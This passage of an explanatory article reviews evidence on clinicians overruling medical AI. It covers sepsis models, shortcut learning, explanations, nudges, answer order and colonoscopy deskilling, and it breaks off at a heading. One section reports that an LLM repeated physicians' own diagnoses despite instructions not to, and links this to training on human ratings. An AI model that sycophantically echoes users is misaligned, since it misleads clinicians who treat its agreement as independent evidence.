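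The 52% is much less informative than the example. It comes from four cases of asthma or a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) showed with six other models that the format of the test also affects the result. On the standard versions of the same four cases, these models chose too low a level in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter and in 50% when they answered in prose. But all of those low-scored prose answers recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24–48 hour category. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but recommended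 emergency care in all 25 trials when it could answer freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that its errors came from the format. Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. They missed at least one warning sign in 6, 11 and 16 of the 50 responses respectively. Rereading an answer won't reveal a warning sign it left out, so the clinician has to go back to the patient.

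### Tools that work worse on local patients

A clinician can use a risk score every day without learning that it performs badly at their hospital. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by researchers in Michigan in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76–0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

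By these figures, only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis (843 of 6,971). Nurses might not recognise a poor model from its false alerts, because sepsis is uncommon and most alerts from a good model are false too. When Wong and colleagues set the second version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. A nurse who responds to 20 alerts would expect two or three true ones if the model is right 12% of the time and five if it is right 25% of the time, a difference that chance could easily hide. Missed cases are even harder to notice, because a doctor who has just diagnosed sepsis has little reason to check whether the model raised an alert.

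Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which reports on a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters.

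Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and lets each hospital adjust it to its own patients. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82–0.92 for the new version across 227,091 encounters, against 0.65–0.84 for the old one. The new version did better at every site, but the meaning of a given score still varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A doctor who moved between the two would have to relearn what a score of 30 means. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

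Thyroid ultrasound software has similar weaknesses. Its performance can change with the make of scanner, according to *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment*. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* reports that developers have tested most decision-support prototypes only in large referral hospitals. An endocrinologist at a small clinic whose scanner differs from those used in testing therefore has reason to give every output less weight, but can't tell which outputs are wrong.

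Software can do part of this check. *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning* describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model designed to reduce false alarms by detecting unfamiliar patients and faulty data.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A tool can also do well in tests by relying on an irrelevant feature of the images. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with purple ink, so ink is probably more common in photographs of melanomas than of harmless moles. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, gave a commercial melanoma tool images of the same moles with and without ink. The ink lowered its specificity from 84% to 46%. Cropping out the ink removed the problem.

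A dermatologist can see the ink, and could clean the skin or crop the photograph and run the tool again. But hardly anyone would think to do this unless they had heard of the problem, and measuring it took a comparison of over 100 moles. Once researchers have found a shortcut like this, clinicians who know about it can catch it in a single patient.

Some shortcuts stay hidden from clinicians. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained software on X-rays from different hospitals. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so recognising the hospital was a good way to predict pneumonia. The software could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that staff place in the picture to show left and right.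 A radiologist at either hospital would see the same sort of marker on every X-ray and have no reason to connect it with the software's errors.

### A tool that predicts the wrong thing

The best-known example of a badly chosen target is software that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the software predicted the cost of a patient's care and used that prediction as a measure of need. US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so the software gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions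 than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its predictions against patients' bills would not have revealed the problem. A doctor might well have thought that one Black patient was sicker than the score suggested. But every score is too low for some patients, and a doctor rarely sees enough patients to tell that this happens more often to one group. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

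*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about clinician review in general, saying that such review assumes a single, neutral reviewer, who will not detect harms to people with a particular combination of characteristics. This seems right for bias that shows up as a difference in averages, but it is less convincing when a clinician knows what the tool predicts. A doctor who knows that a score represents expected cost can ask whether a patient has used little care because they are well, or because they had no insurance or lived far from a clinic.

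### What clinicians would need to be told

Clinicians can't discover most of these problems by themselves, but a few facts about a tool would let them suspect the right outputs.

| What the clinician knows about the tool | What it lets them do |
|---|---|
| Which data it uses, and which results it needs | Notice that the blood count isn't back, or that the tool has no information about dialysis |
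| Which patients and equipment its developers tested it on | Give less weight to its output for other patients and scanners |
| Its sensitivity and specificity at this hospital, with the current version and alert threshold | Work out how much an alert should change their estimate |
| What it predicts, and how its developers measured that | Ask whether a low predicted cost has a cause other than good health |
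| Any shortcuts that researchers have found | Clean off the ink and take another photograph |

How much an alert should change a doctor's estimate depends on how the model performs at that hospital, which the doctor can't learn by examining the patient. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the model's specificity was 83% at the University of Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The likelihood ratio of an alert is therefore about 3.5 in Michigan and 15 in Cleveland. If a doctor puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 10% before the alert, the alert should raise that estimate to about 28% in Michigan and 63% in Cleveland.

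Hospitals can pass on such figures only if they monitor their tools. The calculation also assumes that an alert adds to what the doctor already knows, which isn't always true.

### When the clinician and the tool agree

Clinicians often feel more confident when a tool agrees with them. If both have relied on the same record, agreement is some evidence that the clinician hasn't overlooked a result or made a slip, but not that the record is correct. For example, a doctor and a risk score that both relied on the diagnosis of diabetes in the London man's summary would have agreed about a disease he didn't have.

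The record also reflects what clinicians already suspect. When a doctor who is worried about sepsis orders a blood culture, the order becomes data for the model. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used 77,582 hospital stays to test how much the first version of Epic's model depended on such evidence of suspicion.

| Scores included | AUC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
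|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

About 5% of the patients had sepsis, so an alert that came before clinicians had acted gave them no useful information. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

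Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis and orders a blood culture, and an alert appears soon afterwards. The alert may look the same on the screen whether it came from the order or from evidence the doctor hadn't considered. If it came from the order, the alert would have appeared whether or not the patient had sepsis, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 20%. If it came from the other evidence, with 60% sensitivity and 88% specificity, its likelihood ratio would be 5 and the estimate should rise to about 56%.

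The same applies beyond sepsis. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only basic details about patients and providers and the first day's charges. The charges showed which tests and drugs patients had received, but not test results or vital signs. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. Much of such models' accuracy can therefore come from what clinicians chose to do. Even the timing of a test can be more predictive than its result. The paper cites a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual hour, presumably because someone was worried, were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts.

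Clinicians' suspicions can be useful to other people. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes CONCERN, a warning system for hospital patients that is designed to use signs of nurses' unease, such as notes written at uncommon times and scheduled drugs that a nurse withheld. A high CONCERN score could be news to a doctor who hasn't seen the patient since morning, but the nurse whose notes raised the score would learn little from it, because it mostly reflects their own worry.

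The second version of Epic's model depends much less than the first on what clinicians have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC fell by one to three points, to 0.80–0.90. Agreement between the model and a clinician should therefore count for more. Some caution is still reasonable, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they received cultures and antibiotics. An alert could have prompted those orders and so appeared correct, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version.

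Knowing a model's inputs also helps clinicians decide when to override it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because they suspect a serious condition. The result is normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but the model still gives a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor can safely discount that score because it reflects their own earlier suspicion.

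New evidence from the patient is usually a better test of a diagnosis than a second reading of the same chart. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, advise intensive care doctors to ask whether a diagnosis explains the patient's signs, the order in which they appeared and the response to treatment. They acknowledge that nobody has formally tested how well this works. But a doctor has reason to reconsider a sepsis diagnosis if the patient isn't improving on antibiotics, even if the model gave the same diagnosis.

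## Do explanations, warnings or a different order of work help?

Designers have tried to help clinicians reject wrong advice by adding explanations, warnings or confidence figures, or by asking clinicians for their own opinion first. Any of these might help clinicians tell wrong advice from right, but it might also just make them follow the tool less often, and so reject more good advice too.

These two effects can look the same in an experiment. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70% of cases, and a warning makes them ignore the tool in 20 more cases per 100, whether or not the tool is right. In 100 cases with wrong advice, the doctor then makes 14 more correct diagnoses (70% of 20). In 100 cases with right advice, the doctor makes six more wrong ones. If half of the advice is wrong, as in some experiments, accuracy rises by four points. If only a tenth is wrong, the same warning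 lowers accuracy by four points. Following a tool less often, regardless of whether its advice is right, helps only when the doctor is more accurate than the tool.

### Explanations

Many image-reading tools can produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. If the software diagnosed pneumonia mainly from the patient's shoulder, the heatmap should highlight the shoulder.

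In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased tool. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states decided whether each of nine patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' baseline. With deliberately biased predictions, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary.

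A heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the software's result but not why. An endocrinologist who sees the nodule coloured red learns that the software used the nodule, which they would have assumed anyway. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, warns that a plausible heatmap neither proves the software's reasoning was sound nor prevents over-reliance.

Other kinds of explanation can add just as little. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants used an AI tool's advice to diagnose patients. One group saw figures for the tool's performance, another saw how much each feature of the case had contributed to the prediction, and a third saw examples. All three groups detected 60–62% of the infections, compared with 10% when participants used a clinical prediction rule. The advice helped,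 but feature contributions and examples were no better than performance figures.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of getting the answer right, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. The experiments fit this account. On hard tasks, participants who saw explanations over-relied on the AI less than those who saw only its predictions. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when participants were offered a bonus for doing the task properly. Participants also gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

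If this is right, a heatmap on an X-ray helps little because the clinician still has to read the X-ray, which is most of the work. A note that the nodule has an irregular edge at a marked point would be more useful, since the endocrinologist can check the edge in a few seconds. The account also suggests that clinicians will over-rely on AI most where checking is hardest. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found that ten clinicians went along with an AI's predictions 86% of the time on average, including wrong ones. Their comments suggest that the cases the AI got wrong were much harder to judge.

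### When the tool explains itself in prose

An LLM can give reasons that a doctor can follow, so its explanations should be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without an LLM, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including its errors, in one of three formats.

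| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | List of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (top of the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

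Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the LLM's errors. The results support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the diagnosis with almost no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw the full reasoning. Both groups followed right advice about 60 points more often than wrong advice, compared with only eight points for those who saw the list.

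Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably comes from GPT-4, which was right more often when it had to reason in steps. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the advantage disappeared. They point out that this excludes the cases in which GPT-4's help made the most difference, and the advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more tempting.

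The radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely. When the AI's diagnosis was right, those given step-by-step explanations followed it 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained an error, slightly more often than if it didn't. Some presumably recognised the right diagnosis and didn't need the explanation.

The result for lists is still a useful warning, because a list of possible diagnoses looks like the more cautious format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so physicians stop looking for others.

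Showing the evidence behind an AI's answer may help more than explaining the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 members of the public decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and they rated these documents the most useful information both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, participants opened links to sources only 22–28% of the time. For a hospital, this suggests putting the potassium result beside the LLM's statement about potassium instead of behind a link. However, nobody in these studies was treating a patient, and a doctor has more reason to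 check.

### A nudge with two parts

A nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting it. Qazi and colleagues had shown in an earlier trial that errors planted in AI recommendations mislead even doctors with AI training. In a randomised trial published in June 2026, they tested whether a nudge could reduce this effect. They gave 72 physicians six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that the physician could choose to open. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had trained in using LLMs, for at least ten hours according to the trial's registration.

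Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw two cues. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, a numerical rating and a traffic light assessed the particular recommendation. To set the light, the researchers asked three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) how confident they were in the recommendation and took the average. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three LLMs reported complete confidence.

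The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging, but the score combines the nudge's effect when the advice was wrong with its effect when the advice was right. If all six cases count equally and the nudge made no difference in the three with right advice, it must have added about 15 points in the three with wrong advice. A gain of 20 points with wrong advice and a loss of five with right advice would produce almost the same average. For a tool that is wrong one time in ten, the first pattern would raise scores by about 1.5 points and the second would lower them by 2.5.

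The two cues should also affect physicians differently. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so knowing it can make physicians more or less willing to follow all the recommendations but can't help them identify which to reject. The traffic light changes from case to case, so it could help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The physicians saw both cues together, so the overall result can't show which one helped.

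The light may well have worked better in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and an LLM can probably spot a mistake that it wouldn't have made. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other LLMs may make the same one, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three LLMs that set the light. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then mislead physicians more than no light would.

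### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, 80% of the recommendations marked "80%" should be right. To be useful, the figure also has to be lower when the tool is wrong. A tool that is right in 80% of cases could display "80%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the figure wouldn't help the clinician decide which recommendations to reject.

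An LLM's stated confidence may meet neither condition. The LLM generates the figure as it does the rest of its answer, by producing likely text, and the figure need not be based on any record of how often similar answers were right. This is why Qazi and colleagues averaged three LLMs instead of relying on one. Averaging evens out differences between the models, but it won't help if all of them are overconfident.

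A surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a junior doctor who is making a mistake usually shows signs of it, such as uncertainty in their voice, whereas an AI's wrong answer may sound confident. Of the 22 professionals interviewed, 17 raised this worry.

There are better ways to estimate an LLM's uncertainty than asking it how certain it is. Warren and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false" when giving its verdict. They used an openly available model because the calculation needs access to those probabilities. Another way is to ask the LLM the same question several times, since widely varying answers are a sign of uncertainty. Either measure would still need checking against confirmed diagnoses, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

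Warren and colleagues also cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. These phrases should help doctors tell correct answers from incorrect ones if the LLM uses them only when it is likely to be wrong. Doctors will probably learn to ignore a phrase that comes with every answer, because it is then just a general warning.

### Making clinicians commit first

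Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. They usually have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, as participants do in many experiments on reliance.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that explanations often fail because people take mental shortcuts instead of analysing the advice, and that cognitive forcing helps but makes tools less usable. Clinicians can avoid a tool they find tiresome. Emergency doctors in the SHAKED study lost interest in an LLM within four weeks, even without the extra step of writing down their own answer first. A department could perhaps require that step only for decisions where a wrong answer does serious harm.

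Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that a clinician will think harder about that advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the grade, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Only changing a reading because of a missed finding clearly involves looking at the image again.

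It is also unclear whether committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Reluctance to drop a first answer may explain some of the under-reliance in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments, and it would protect against wrong advice only by making clinicians reject right advice too. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much difference committing first made.

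### AI first or AI second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The team, which included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six of the written cases from Goh and colleagues' trial. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system and could revise their answers.

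The AI was GPT-4 with special instructions. After the physician and the AI had each given an opinion, the AI could produce a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
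| AI alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues report 90% for the AI alone in their abstract, which seems to be the median. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. They were also about a minute faster per case, though this could be due to chance.

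Both groups gained much more than the physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design. Part of the gain may have come simply from pasting in the case, which put the AI's diagnosis in front of the physician, whereas some participants in the earlier trial may never have asked for one. The physicians in the newer trial also had more experience with LLMs.

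Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show which order makes physicians better at rejecting wrong advice. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians, so a workflow that only increased deference would have looked like an improvement. Similarly, a general warning can look effective in a trial where half of the advice is wrong. There is some evidence of harm among the physicians who answered first, because their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, although they rose in 52.

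When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. LLMs tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. If a physician mentions their own diagnosis when asking an LLM for a second opinion, the LLM may repeat much of it, so the physician should not treat the agreement as independent support. The system can avoid this fairly easily by getting the LLM's opinion from the case alone and adding the physician's answer only when it compares the two.

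Six of the 43 physicians who had to answer first departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Nobody in the other group did. A facilitator was present throughout, so busy clinicians working without one would probably skip the step more often.

An AI tool can also show its suggestions while the doctor is still talking to the patient. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool. Doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the tool.

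The tool also ran in the background of the consultations where doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations when the suggestions were visible and 38.8% when they were hidden. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the tool's influence than the 55.8%, but it wasn't statistically significant.

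The timing of a suggestion may matter more than any explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Wrong advice could also be more persuasive if it came early, so a hospital would want to know how accurate the tool is before deciding when to show its output.

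Answering first has a further advantage for the endocrinologist, who can't unsee a flag. It preserves the estimate that the flag should update.

A record of first answers would also help the hospital. In an experiment described in the thyroid review, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI software. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% accurate afterwards. Those averages could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that good and bad changes cancelled out. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* therefore recommends keeping before-and-after records in practice, as researchers do in experiments.

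## Does using AI wear away the skill needed to overrule it?

A hospital that kept clinicians' first answers for several years could also see whether those answers were getting worse. Even a modest decline could matter. In the earlier example, the tool is right in 90% of cases, and the clinician raises accuracy to 91.5% by catching 60% of its errors and overriding only 5% of its right answers. If the clinician caught only 40% of the errors and still overrode 5% of the right answers, they would fix four cases in every 100 and spoil 4.5. Accuracy would fall to 89.5%, slightly below that of the tool alone.

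*Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could harm clinicians' skills. Deskilling is losing a skill already learned. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work, and mis-skilling is learning the tool's errors or biases.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

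Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the same doctors used the software on some days and not on others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

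When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The confidence interval for the six-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients.

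But the patients seen before and after AI was introduced may have differed. Switching the software on and off by date makes the colonoscopies with and without AI in the second period comparable with each other, but not with those in the first. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, with and without AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't fully check this, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison.

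Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' unaided performance had declined and that AI compensated for only part of the decline. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups had also been using it and may have lost skill too. The same pattern would appear if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

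The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for two thirds of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been about 26.4%. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were initially highest. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which could explain who declined most, but this would explain the overall drop only if the first period was unusually good for the group as a whole.

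Critics also point out that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a decline of a fifth that narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at 0.06 per colonoscopy, but there were too few to rule out a large decline.

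Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have concentrated less on the days without it rather than lost a skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on, and that habit could carry over to days without it. The study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they were hurrying.

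The Polish team called its work "hypothesis-generating" in reply to letters about the study, including one under the same title from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

### Studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

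| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors performed about as well at the end as at the start, and three of the six improved. The result doesn't rule out a moderate drop, of up to about five points. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it and not used it effectively, in which case they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

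Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested without it, whereas the doctors in Norway no longer had the software. Deskilling might therefore be temporary. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline among doctors in Japan who were also still using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with the software in half of its rooms. Without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates stayed about the same.

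Ordinary practice over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software. Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss is unlikely among experienced endoscopists, though a smaller or temporary one is still possible.

There is less evidence from other specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, the staff who perform ultrasound scans, so it is still unclear whether using AI erodes skill in thyroid ultrasound.

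### Trainees who never learn the skill

Trainees seem more at risk than experts, because they have no unaided skill to rely on. The inexperienced doctors in Norway did no worse after the software was removed. They also did no better once the results were adjusted for the kinds of patients they saw, although about 17 months had passed on average. Some did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial is weak evidence about any one trainee. All had done at least 100 before the trial began, so none was a complete beginner.

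Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues tested beginners more directly in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (2026). They randomly assigned students to an hour's teaching on tooth decay in X-rays, with or without AI markings. The next day, 79 students took a test without AI. The AI group averaged 27.7 out of 60 and the other group 27.4. But both groups had scored slightly higher before the lesson, so there is no sign that either kind of teaching worked, and the study can't show whether AI prevents students from learning.

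Better evidence of harm comes from outside medicine. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults in it, especially if they used the AI passively. Finding faults in code is fairly similar to finding them in an AI recommendation.

AI can also help people learn. In a small trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 radiology residents learned to grade breast ultrasounds. Those who practised with diagnostic software averaged 52 points, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The effect on trainees probably depends on whether they have to work out an answer themselves, and on a busy ward they may have little reason to.

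### Trainees who learn the tool's mistakes

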